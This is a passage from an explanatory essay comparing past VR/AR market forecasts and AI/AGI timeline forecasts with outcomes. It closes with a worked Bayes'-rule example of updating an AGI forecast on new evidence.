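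Hardware sales in 2025 almost certainly fell below Goldman's entire, apparently wide range of forecasts. Even with delayed uptake, the bank expected sales of $15 billion that year, slightly more than the $14 billion it gave for game consoles, so none of its three scenarios allowed for headsets remaining a smaller business than consoles. To reach $15 billion, 7.5 million devices would have had to sell for an average of $2,000 each. Meta shipped 72% of all the devices sold that year, glasses included, and its whole VR and AR division took in $2.21 billion.

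Most of the error in the 2020 totals came from AR. IDC (2022) put VR at more than 70% of spending on the two technologies. If its share was already 70% in 2020, people spent about $8.4 billion on VR and $3.6 billion on AR. Digi-Capital's original forecast would then have been 3.6 times too high for VR and 33 times too high for AR. Unlike VR headsets, the AR glasses that were meant to replace the phone didn't exist. According to unwire.hk's *Apple 裁減逾 200 人 VR 團隊大縮水 資源全面轉投智能眼鏡開發* (2026), the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo still doesn't expect AR glasses with see-through optics from Apple before 2029. The AR forecasts therefore failed partly because the technology wasn't ready, and only the smaller VR error was mostly a misjudgment of demand.

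### One firm's forecasts for 2020

IDC published a new forecast every few months, so its expectations for 2020 can be followed almost up to that year. It first cut its 2020 forecast in February 2017, to $143.3 billion, in *Worldwide Spending on Augmented and Virtual Reality Forecast to Reach $13.9 Billion*. By August, IDC's *Worldwide Spending on Augmented and Virtual Reality Expected to Double or More* (2017) forecast a total of nearly $215 billion for 2021. Two later editions, in THE Journal's *Virtual and Augmented Reality to Nearly Double Each Year Through 2021* (2017) and IDC's *Worldwide Spending on Augmented and Virtual Reality Expected to Surpass $20 Billion* (2018), forecast slower growth.

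In June 2019, IDC's *Commercial and Public Sector Investments Will Drive Worldwide AR/VR Spending* forecast spending of $160 billion for 2023, almost exactly what the firm had once expected for 2020. Five months later, IDC's *Worldwide spending on augmented and virtual reality expected to reach $18.8 billion* (2019) gave that figure for 2020, the firm's last forecast before the year began.

| Published | Spending in the year of publication | Forecast for 2020 | Longest-range forecast |
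|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $5.2 billion | $162 billion | The same |
| February 2017 | $13.9 billion | $143 billion | The same |
| August 2017 | $11.4 billion | $91–108 billion (implied) | $215 billion in 2021 |
| December 2017 | $9.1 billion | About $70 billion (implied) | – |
| December 2018 | $12.1 billion | About $35 billion (implied) | – |
| June 2019 | $16.8 billion | About $30 billion (implied) | $160 billion in 2023 |
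| November 2019 | $10.5 billion | $18.8 billion | – |
| November 2020 | $12.0 billion | $12.0 billion | $72.8 billion in 2024 |
| November 2022 | $13.8 billion | – | $50.9 billion in 2026 |

The implied figures come from IDC's growth rates. In August 2017, for example, IDC expected spending to at least double in each of the next four years, from $11.4 billion in 2017 to $215 billion in 2021. Its forecast for 2020 therefore had to be between $91 billion, which is the 2017 figure doubled three times, and $108 billion, which is half the 2021 figure.

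The pandemic explains little of the forecast's error. IDC had already cut its forecast from $162 billion to $18.8 billion by November 2019, and that cut made up about 95% of the total correction.

Each time IDC revised its forecast, it lowered its figure for the current year but still predicted steep growth afterwards. It expected spending to grow 131% in 2017, 96% in 2018, 69% in 2019 and 79% in 2020. Its later estimates put growth at about 49%, 33%, minus 13% and 14% respectively. These later figures are rough because IDC also revised its estimates of past years. The growth rate it published in November 2020 implies that spending in 2019 was only about $8.4 billion, half of what it had forecast in the middle of that year. From 2016 to 2022, spending grew about 15% a year.

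The original forecast overestimated the market's growth, though in 2020 someone could have defended it as merely three years late. Growth at a steady rate from $5.2 billion to $162 billion would have taken spending past $12 billion in 2017, a level it reached in 2020. But a market following that curve three years late would have been worth about $69 billion in 2022, five times IDC's estimate for that year. A late market and a small one look the same for the first few years, so a forecaster who assumes the market is late can keep the predicted size and change only the date.

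IDC has kept doing this with shipments. IDC (2025) expected shipments of mixed-reality headsets, which use cameras to show the wearer's surroundings, to grow from 3.3 million in 2025 to more than 15.2 million in 2029. Late in 2025, it predicted that shipments of mixed- and virtual-reality headsets together would fall 42.8% that year and rebound in 2026, according to TelecomLead's *Global XR Device Market Forecast*. The rebound hasn't come. IDC's *Display Glasses Carry the Market as Headset Demand Cools* reports that mixed-reality headset shipments fell 22.3% in the second quarter of 2026 and forecasts a 27.2% fall for the year. IDC expects the whole market, now led by glasses, to grow 9.5% in 2026 and 78.6% in 2027.

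IDC also expects virtual reality to "fade from the market", but this partly reflects how it classifies headsets. It counts newer ones such as Meta's Quest 3 as mixed reality because they can show the room as well as a simulated world.

Many of the clients who pay IDC for these forecasts sell the products or invest in them, and they can use a large number in a business plan. In October 2017, eight months after IDC had lowered its $162 billion forecast, *Why Investing in Obstacles to Augmented Reality Today Could Result in Billions* (Samit, 2017) cited that figure as a reason to invest. This doesn't show that IDC inflated its forecasts, and it did publish every downgrade. But a forecast that is too high does such a firm little harm, and the people who repeat it may not check for a newer one.

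### Good headsets, few buyers

Meta, formerly Facebook, has spent more than anyone testing demand for VR. Its VR and AR division, Reality Labs, lost $17.73 billion in 2024 and $19.19 billion in 2025, according to Auganix's *Reality Labs Burns $19 Billion in 2025 as Meta Signals No Slowdown*. The division lost almost nine dollars for every dollar of revenue in 2025, though it also pays for research on glasses and other future products. Its losses since Meta began reporting them had reached close to $88 billion, according to TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026). It lost another $4.13 billion in the third quarter.

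The money did produce the best-selling VR headset ever, the Quest 2, but even the most generous estimates put its sales at about 20 million, according to Engadget's *Why Apple Vision Pro never took off like Meta's VR headsets* (2026). By comparison, Sony sold more than 100 million PlayStation 4 consoles. If each Quest 2 had introduced two people to VR, the total would be 40 million people, or 4% of Zuckerberg's goal of one billion.

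Sales have since fallen. Shipments of Quest headsets dropped 42.3% in 2025, according to Ubrani and Llamas. Counterpoint Research's *Global AR VR Market Insights and Development Trends Q4 2025* gives a smaller fall of 28% for VR headsets from all makers. Supply problems contributed in 2025, and in April 2026 Meta raised its prices because memory chips had become more expensive. But annual sales were low long before that. The research firm SuperData counted 6.3 million VR devices shipped in 2016, which Tracy, a reporter at the Daily Dot, described as well below estimates. None of the later full-year figures for headset shipments cited here is higher.

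Meta is now cutting back. Meta (2026) expects Reality Labs to lose $18–19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027, as it moves money into other priorities, mainly AI. Zuckerberg told investors in October that Meta would release new VR devices only when it had major breakthroughs, according to Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026). The next device, planned for spring 2027, will cost $1,299.99.

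Apple's Vision Pro was a closer test of whether better hardware would attract buyers. It went on sale in early 2024 for $3,499, and Engadget describes it as a polished product with extraordinary capabilities. IDC estimated shipments of about 390,000 in the first year but only 45,000 in the last quarter of 2025, just after Apple had released a faster version. Estimates of total sales range from under 500,000 (Engadget) to about 600,000 (unwire.hk).

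The price put off most people, so the Vision Pro's sales can't show how well an equally good headset would sell at $500. Engadget also blames the lack of apps. Developers wouldn't write apps for a device with so few owners, and few people would buy it without more apps. Forecasters who extend a smooth curve overlook this problem because they assume that early sales will attract the software that leads to later sales.

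Reports differ on what Apple will do next. According to unwire.hk, the company has cancelled two successors to the Vision Pro. Entrepreneur's *Apple's Vision Pro Was Supposed to 'Revolutionize' Work* (2026) reports that Apple has cut about 100 Vision Pro jobs but insists that the product isn't going away, and that the company may release a new model as early as 2028.

### Analysts and futurists on size, timing and use

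Ray Kurzweil predicted dates for VR well before the analysts did. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he wrote that by 2019 people would routinely use three-dimensional displays built into glasses and contact lenses as their main way of interacting with computers and one another. In a 2005 talk, he predicted full-immersion VR by 2010, with images written directly onto the retina.

Neither prediction came true on time. Kurzweil predicted routine use, so only a lenient marker would count the existence of VR in 2019 or the current sales of display glasses. People bought 5.5 million AR and VR devices in 2020, while Apple alone sold about 226 million iPhones in 2024. The 2019 prediction is at least seven years late, and the 2010 one at least sixteen. Kurzweil's choice of glasses over bulky headsets looks better now than it did in 2019, as glasses that work as a screen made up 46%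 of the devices IDC tracked in the second quarter of 2026.

Only the analysts predicted how big virtual reality would become in numbers that can be compared with the outcome, and the best-known predictions were 10 to 16 times too high. Kurzweil wrote "routinely" instead of giving a number, but the word implies at least hundreds of millions of users, so his error was probably as large. Both groups were also too early. Kurzweil expected everyday use by 2019, and Digi-Capital, ABI Research and IDC expected a huge market by 2020.

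The analysts did somewhat better on what people would use the devices for. Goldman Sachs expected video games to come first among consumer uses and to be the largest source of software revenue in 2025, at $11.6 billion out of $35 billion. Games did come first, and accounted for 53% of AR and VR sales in 2020. IDC wrongly expected hospitals, factories and offices to become the main buyers. In December 2017 it forecast that businesses and public bodies would account for more than 85% of spending by 2021, but in late 2022 it estimated that spending was split almost evenly between consumers and organisations. Kurzweil expected VR to become a general way of communicating, but for most people it hasn't.

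In 2018 Gartner left VR off its Hype Cycle for emerging technologies because it considered VR close to mature. This was a defensible judgement about the hardware, since anyone could buy a working headset. But a reader who took "mature" to mean that a mass market was about to follow would have been badly wrong. A technology can also leave the chart this way without anyone checking Gartner's estimate of how many years it would take.

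### Capability and demand

The least accurate forecasts extrapolated steep growth from a very small base. In August 2016, IDC had little more than a year of meaningful sales data, and most of its curve was an assumption about future sales. METR's time horizons for AI systems are better evidence because they come from several years of measurements, but extending them to year-long tasks also goes far beyond the data.

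In February 2017, IDC expected spending of $13.9 billion that year, but by December it had lowered this to $9.1 billion. The revision gave readers good reason to distrust its forecast for 2020 three years before it came due. Readers can check an AGI forecast early in the same way if it also predicts what AI systems will do next year, but not if it gives only a date for AGI.

Company leaders and research firms also have this commercial incentive when they forecast AI, more so than the volunteers on Metaculus, who have nothing to sell.

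It would be a mistake, however, to adjust analysts' dates for the first AGI by the size of the VR error. The VR forecasts were about demand, which depends on millions of decisions to buy a product and keep using it, while a forecast of the first AGI is about whether anyone can build it at all. If the question in 2015 had been when a company would sell an immersive headset that ordinary households could afford, the optimists would have been right within about a year. The first AGI could be a single system that one company uses internally, and it would count under most definitions even if nobody else ever paid for it.

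The VR record is more relevant to AI forecasts that are partly about demand. Gartner's rating of AGI concerns widespread use, and one of the AI Futures Project's methods relies on the leading AI company's revenue. LEAP requires AGI to be on sale but doesn't require anyone to buy it. There is reason to expect stronger demand for AGI than for headsets, because employers already pay people to do the work it would do, whereas headset makers had to persuade people to take up a new activity. That makes a market likely but leaves open how fast it would grow.

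Demand can also affect capability indirectly, because sales help pay for research. Weak sales don't stop a rich company quickly. Meta kept funding Reality Labs through about $92 billion of losses, but eventually began moving the money elsewhere. If AI revenue fell well short of what investors expect, developers would probably buy less computing power, and forecasts that assume the spending will continue would turn out too early.

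## How past forecasts about AI have turned out

People have predicted human-level AI since the 1950s, and some of their dates passed long ago. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote that within twenty years, or by 1985, machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach quoted another founder, Marvin Minsky, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years, or by 1978 at the latest. Minsky later said Darrach had misquoted him.

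Both predictions were badly wrong, but they weren't typical. When the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the early 1970s, most did not expect human-level AI by 2014. Magazines prefer to print bold dates, and later writers mostly remember the ones that failed.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

The best-known study of past AI forecasts is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Researchers had collected 257 predictions about AI from literature published since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong converted each of these to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the median answer of a survey. Michie's survey therefore counted as one prediction, the same as Darrach's article.

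Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts added no value in predicting dates.

That conclusion rests on a mistake, which Katja Grace described in 2016 in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* The spreadsheet had a column for how each person arrived at a date, but none for expertise. One entry in that column was "expert authority", which usually meant an expert's unexplained intuition. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read it as a label for experts, so they counted experts who gave reasons as non-experts. Rodney Brooks and Ray Kurzweil appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction, and Armstrong counted the predictions again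 by profession.

| Group | Dates 10–25 years ahead | Dates more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers and futurists gave similar dates, other AI researchers gave later ones, and everyone else gave the latest. These differences don't show which group was right. AGI researchers may expect AGI sooner because they know more, or because people who think it is near are more likely to work on it. Armstrong also warns that the data are very sparse.

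The preference for dates about twenty years ahead remains after the correction in every group except "everyone else". A twenty-year forecast isn't unreasonable in itself, but people have made it in different decades. AI Impacts notes that, apart from the very oldest, older and newer predictions have a fairly similar spread. This is weak evidence that forecasters weren't responding much to events. Surveys of AI researchers since 2016 don't follow this pattern, as respondents put HLMI 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away at the end of 2024.

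Armstrong and Sotala examined 55 AGI predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. This contradicts the popular theory that people predict AGI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death.

People often make a looser claim, that forecasters predict AGI within their own lifetime. The study didn't test this claim, because a predicted date thirty years before the forecaster's death would support it but count against the stricter one. The looser claim is probably true of many forecasters, but it reveals little about their motives. A 40-year-old who expects to live to 80 can predict AGI in twenty years without any thought of living forever.

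Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) used several well-known predictions as case studies in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They again found that experts were overconfident and that explicit models were better than expert judgement.

### Milestones in the researchers' surveys

Few of the predicted dates for AGI have passed, so forecasts have mostly been checked against smaller advances. In 2016 the AI Impacts survey asked researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to proving new theorems. In June 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the researchers' median dates with what had happened. He counted six milestones that came earlier than predicted and six that came later or were overdue. (His table seems to list eight late ones, though one of them missed by only half a year.) Researchers had expected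 AI to write a high-school history essay in 2023, and Alexander judged that it did. Only one milestone, beating the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds*, fell outside the range researchers were 90% sure of.

The 2022 survey repeated the questions, and the answers were much less accurate. By June 2023 AI had reached nine of the milestones, all earlier than the researchers had predicted. For eight of the nine, they had given less than a 10% chance of that happening so soon. They expected AI to become good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although a program had beaten a former champion in 2019. Questions about milestones AI had already reached may have confused respondents, but Alexander also looked at five milestones that ChatGPT reached three months after the survey, for which the researchers had predicted waits of four to ten years.

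Alexander suspects that people answer with a number of years that sounds about right, whatever year they are asked. In the six years between the two surveys, the forecast date for the typical milestone moved three years later. That is halfway between keeping the same date, which would mean no change, and always giving the same number of years, which would move the date by six. A researcher who always answers "six years" will be right about an event that is six years away but far off about one that is three months away, so some of the 2016 survey's success was probably luck.

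The largest error on the list is now in mathematics. In 2016 researchers expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066. In 2022 they said 2037, and in 2023 they said 22 years, or about 2045, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946. Princeton mathematician Noga Alon called it arguably the best-known problem in its subfield, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. In July a mathematician at Anthropic announced that the company's model Claude Fable had found a counterexample to another famous conjecture. If results like these are worthy of a top journal, the three predictions were 40, 11 and 19 years too late.

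Nine milestones on the 2016 list that AI had not reached by mid-2023 have a median forecast date of 2026, including beating the best humans in a five-kilometre race, assembling any Lego set and composing a Top 40 song. Any that AI hasn't reached by the end of that year will count as late, so the researchers could still turn out to have been too optimistic more often than not.

Metaculus has a larger record of questions with definite answers. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. Metaculus forecasts beat Laplace's rule of succession by 1.25 points overall and by 0.88 on AI questions. The AI forecasts were useful, but their advantage was about 30% smaller. Either AI is harder to predict or the site asks harder questions about it.

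### Superforecasters and experts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the predictions on the 38 of 172 questions that have resolved. Four of the results on AI surprised both groups.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
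|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If each row is treated as a yes-or-no question, the Brier scores average 0.82 for superforecasters and 0.58 for experts, both far worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. There are only four questions, and faster progress in language models probably explains all four misses, so they are weaker evidence than four independent errors would be.

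The forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Neither was more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend, partly because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but there was no good evidence that the median was more accurate than the rule.

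LEAP, the same institute's continuing panel, has so far made similar errors about AI. *Introducing LEAP* reports that 23% of the panel's experts and 6% of the public expected AI to have mastered FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. The best score reached 94% in September 2026.

In late 2025 a panel forecast the best score AI models would get on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. That was only five of 15 problems, so the result is less dramatic than it sounds. A reader pointed out that earlier models had together solved three of the 15, though none had solved more than one.

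The panel's forecasts of time horizons were also too low. In April and May 2026, the median expert expected the best 80% time horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the horizon would reach eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. Getting there from 3.1 hours takes 1.4 doublings, which would happen by October 2026 if the horizon keeps doubling every four months, or by February 2027 if it keeps doubling every seven.

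### Enthusiasts, and a forecaster who scored himself

At the start of 2025 the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its followers to forecast the coming year. The 421 who answered were mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

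In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself on their forecasts for the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, that researchers had underestimated it less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

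| Measure | Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | AI Digest survey | 1.1 at end of 2025 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | AI Digest survey | 88% at end of 2025 | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | AI Digest survey | 60% at end of 2025 | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking tasks | AI Digest survey | 62% at end of 2025 | 82% |
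| FrontierMath | AI Digest survey | 40% at end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath | Todd | 32% at end of 2026 | 94% in September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hardest problems | LEAP experts | 14% in 2026 | At least 33% soon after the survey |
| 80% time horizon | LEAP experts | 3.4 hours at end of 2026 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | AI Digest survey | $16 billion at end of 2025 | $30.4 billion |
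| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion at end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | AI Digest survey | 2% at end of 2025 | 0.6% |

The AI Digest forecasters predicted test scores well, missing badly only on Cybench. As a group, they expected AGI soon, and they did better than LEAP's more cautious experts on similar questions. This is only weak evidence that people with early AGI dates understand AI better, because within the AI Digest survey, those who expected HLMI by 2030 were very slightly less accurate than those who expected it later, by a margin that could easily be chance.

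Todd is assessing his own forecasts, and he has a stake in the result. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. An article showing that progress was faster than almost anyone expected supports his side. However, readers can check his figures, and he reports his failures. Three of his five formal forecasts fell within the ranges he gave, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. The period he chose is a more serious limitation. Eighteen months of fast progress will make cautious forecasters look bad, just as the disappointing results of early 2025 temporarily made bold ones look bad.

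The AI Futures Project has also graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*. In an August 2026 update cited by Todd, it estimated that events had moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, an event the scenario places in April 2027, two years after its publication, would happen between mid-2027 and early 2028. Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts anyone made, but even it underestimated revenue. It gave the largest AI company a yearly rate of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

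Forecasters often grade their own predictions, as with Brooks and the *State of AI Report*, because few other people do it. An outside grader might be stricter, but readers at least have a list of old predictions to check.

### What company leaders promised

The best-known failed forecasts by company leaders are about what AI would do in 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists predictions by Musk, Amodei and Altman that it grades as misses. The site names no author and uses two AI models to check its verdicts, so it's more useful as a list of claims than as evidence of whether they came true. *Introducing LEAP* collects several longer-range predictions by the same three men.

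| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, xAI | December 2024 | AI is smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei, Anthropic | Early 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | 2025 | Missed |
| Altman, OpenAI | Early 2025 | AI agents join the workforce | 2025 | Missed, by the Ledger's standard |
| Amodei | January 2025 | AI is better than almost all humans at almost all things | End of 2027 | Open |
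| Altman | January 2025 | AGI arrives during Donald Trump's second term | January 2029 | Open |
| Amodei | May 2025 | AI raises unemployment to 10–20% | May 2030 | Open |
| Musk | December 2024 | AI is smarter than all humans combined | 2030 | Open |

Altman's prediction about agents is the hardest of these to judge. Companies did start using AI agents in 2025, but whether the agents "joined the workforce" depends on how much work they must do to qualify.

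Todd's rule for reading such claims is that whatever a company leader expects within six months will take six to 18 months. This is a much smaller correction than the record on self-driving cars suggests, but it's hard to apply to longer forecasts. In January 2025, Amodei's forecast ran to the end of 2027, almost three years away. If leaders are up to a year late regardless of the forecast's length, the AI he predicted should arrive by the end of 2028. If things take up to three times as long as leaders say, it could arrive as late as the end of 2033.

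The fourth miss in the Ledger came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneering neural network researcher, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States rose 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. The Ledger tests whether radiologists lost their jobs, whereas Hinton predicted that software would read scans better than they could. The employment figures show that his advice was bad, but they don't measure how good the software was in 2021.

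People who doubted AI have also made wrong forecasts. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that no language model would ever learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within a year, GPT-4 could correctly answer a question about this. The only correct forecast among the Ledger's five settled ones came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who warns of AI's dangers. He bet that an AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

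### A famous problem in mathematics

The December 2024 survey of AI researchers asked when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd reports a median answer of about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. If the proof holds, the median forecast was about 28 years too late.

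Mathematicians haven't yet validated the proof, and Todd warns that this could take several years, so it is too early to judge the forecast on that result alone. The rest of the evidence still suggests that 2054 was much too late. In October OpenAI released solutions to hundreds more open problems. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote that he had considered one of the results "complete science fiction", and Roman Sauer recognised a favourite technique of his own in the solutions to two very different problems. These were first impressions within days of the release, and the solutions could still contain errors.

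The forecast may also be hard to score even if every proof is correct. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* reports that Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, worked on a major open problem with a mathematician from Anthropic and AI models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. He says a parallel effort at OpenAI built on their work before it was public. If people and several AI systems each supply part of a proof, someone has to decide how much human help an AI can have and still get credit for it.

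The researchers' answers were also hard to reconcile with one another. In the same survey, they put HLMI at 2042, twelve years before they expected AI to solve a famous open problem. Some may have reasoned that HLMI wouldn't have to solve such a problem because no human worker can. Since the previous survey, in 2023, the date for HLMI had moved five years earlier, while the date for the open problem had moved about four years later, from about 2050.

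Other groups expected this sooner, though few expected it by 2026. LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict fast progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that in 2000 the mathematician Timothy Gowers expected computers to help mathematicians for a time and then to transform pure mathematics during the next century. His forecast has held up well so far, but its hundred-year window makes it hard to get wrong.

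In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have called an AI that solved Millennium problems a reason to panic. He complains that sceptics now name a new test each time AI passes the old one. He is relying on memory, and his colleagues never wrote their test down. His account still illustrates why a written test is useful, since people can otherwise change the test after the event and never be proved wrong.

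### Test scores, jobs and AGI

Since 2022, AI's test scores have risen faster than forecasters expected. The forecasts that proved too early were mostly about AI replacing people, such as Altman's about agents and Hinton's about radiologists. Economic forecasts in general have not been too early. Revenue grew about twice as fast as the AI Digest forecasters expected. According to Todd, most people expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. He and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment or national income by now, and there hasn't been one. This record only partly supports the common view that AI has become capable sooner than forecasters expected and useful later, a version of which Epoch AI quotes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

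Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts of test scores were too low. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how scores grow. If a score has just risen from 2% to 4% in three months, adding two points every three months gives 10% after another nine months, but continued doubling gives 32%. Growth has to slow near 100%, so extending a curve can also produce forecasts that are too high, as with SWE-Bench Verified.

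The choice of tests probably contributes too. Researchers build new benchmarks from problems that current AI can't solve, so early scores are close to zero and look as if they will stay there. Companies then work to raise them, especially on tests they use to advertise new models.

Benchmarks also leave out much of what makes real work hard. RE-Bench is meant to measure how well AI can automate AI research, but Epoch AI points out that its tasks are tidy and give fast feedback, while real research can involve millions of lines of code and many jobs running at once. A system can therefore beat experts on the benchmark and still be unable to replace them. The same gap between test performance and real work was partly responsible for the delays in self-driving cars.

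Whether an AGI date is more likely to be too late or too early therefore depends on the definition. Metaculus's "weakly general" question is a list of four tests, so its forecasters could underestimate AI progress, as others did on FrontierMath. The automated coder and LEAP's AGI are closer to Altman's prediction about agents, because both require AI that could replace skilled workers. HLMI is also about capability, but its "every task" includes the untidy tasks that benchmarks leave out.

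Forecasters who agree about future benchmark scores can still disagree about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median forecast was then about 2031, and Ege Erdil, who argued that AGI was several decades away. They differed mainly over how much high scores show about progress toward AGI. If Erdil is right, even a perfect forecast of next year's scores would be little help in predicting the date. Similarly, the participants in the 2022 tournament who did best on the short-term questions had no distinctive view of the chance of catastrophe by 2100.

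People who underestimated AI's test scores should still move their AGI dates earlier if they based those dates on slow progress in the scores. People who expect AGI late because they think workers are hard to replace have less reason to change their dates, since the forecasting failures of 2025 support their view.

The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022, superforecasters put the chance of this at 1% and experts put it at 9%.

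## How far one research advance should move an estimate

How much a new AI system should change a forecast of when AGI will arrive depends less on how impressive the system is than on how surprising the system would be if AGI were still far away. Forecasters can calculate the change with Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory.

### Bayes' rule and an invented forecast

The rule is simplest in odds, *p*/(1 − *p*):

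odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a factor of 1 and shouldn't change anyone's mind, however exciting it is.

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, 40% in 2031–40, 25% in 2041–60 and 15% later or never. The forecaster then asks whether anyone will build an AI system by the end of 2027 that learns a new office job by doing it, as a human recruit does. Such an advance seems more likely if AGI is close.

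| When AGI arrives | Probability now | Chance of the advance in that case | The two multiplied | Probability if the advance happens | Probability if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2030 | 20% | 0.8 | 0.16 | 29% | 9% |
| 2031–40 | 40% | 0.6 | 0.24 | 43% | 36% |
| 2041–60 | 25% | 0.4 | 0.10 | 18% | 34% |
| Later or never | 15% | 0.4 | 0.06 | 11% | 20% |

The products add up to 0.56, which is the forecaster's overall probability that the advance will happen. Dividing each product by 0.56 gives the new probabilities if it does. The last column uses the same calculation with the chances that the advance doesn't happen (0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6).

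We can estimate the median by spreading each period's probability evenly over its years. The forecaster initially gives a 20% chance by the end of 2030, so reaching 50% takes another 30 points. The next ten years account for 40 points, which puts the median three-quarters of the way through them, in mid-2038. The median moves to the start of 2036 if the advance happens and to late 2043 if it doesn't.

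The odds formula gives the same answer for the first period. A 20% chance equals odds of 0.25. The advance has a 0.8 chance if AGI arrives by 2030 and an average chance of 0.5 if it doesn't, so the Bayes factor is 1.6. Multiplying the odds by this factor gives new odds of 0.4, which is a 29% chance.

The invention was important, but it changed the forecast by only two and a half years because the forecaster had already given it a better than even chance. The original date of mid-2038 therefore included most of its effect.

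### Expected news and missing news

The forecaster has a 56% chance of raising the estimate for AGI by 2030 to 28.6% and a 44% chance of lowering it to 9.1%. The average, weighted by those chances, is exactly 20%, the same as the current estimate. The two always match for someone who follows Bayes' rule, so anyone who expects to raise a probability next year, on average, should raise it now.

The more confidently a forecaster expects an advance, the less the forecast should change if the advance arrives, and the more it should change if the advance doesn't. The next table shows how three different advances would change the same starting forecast.

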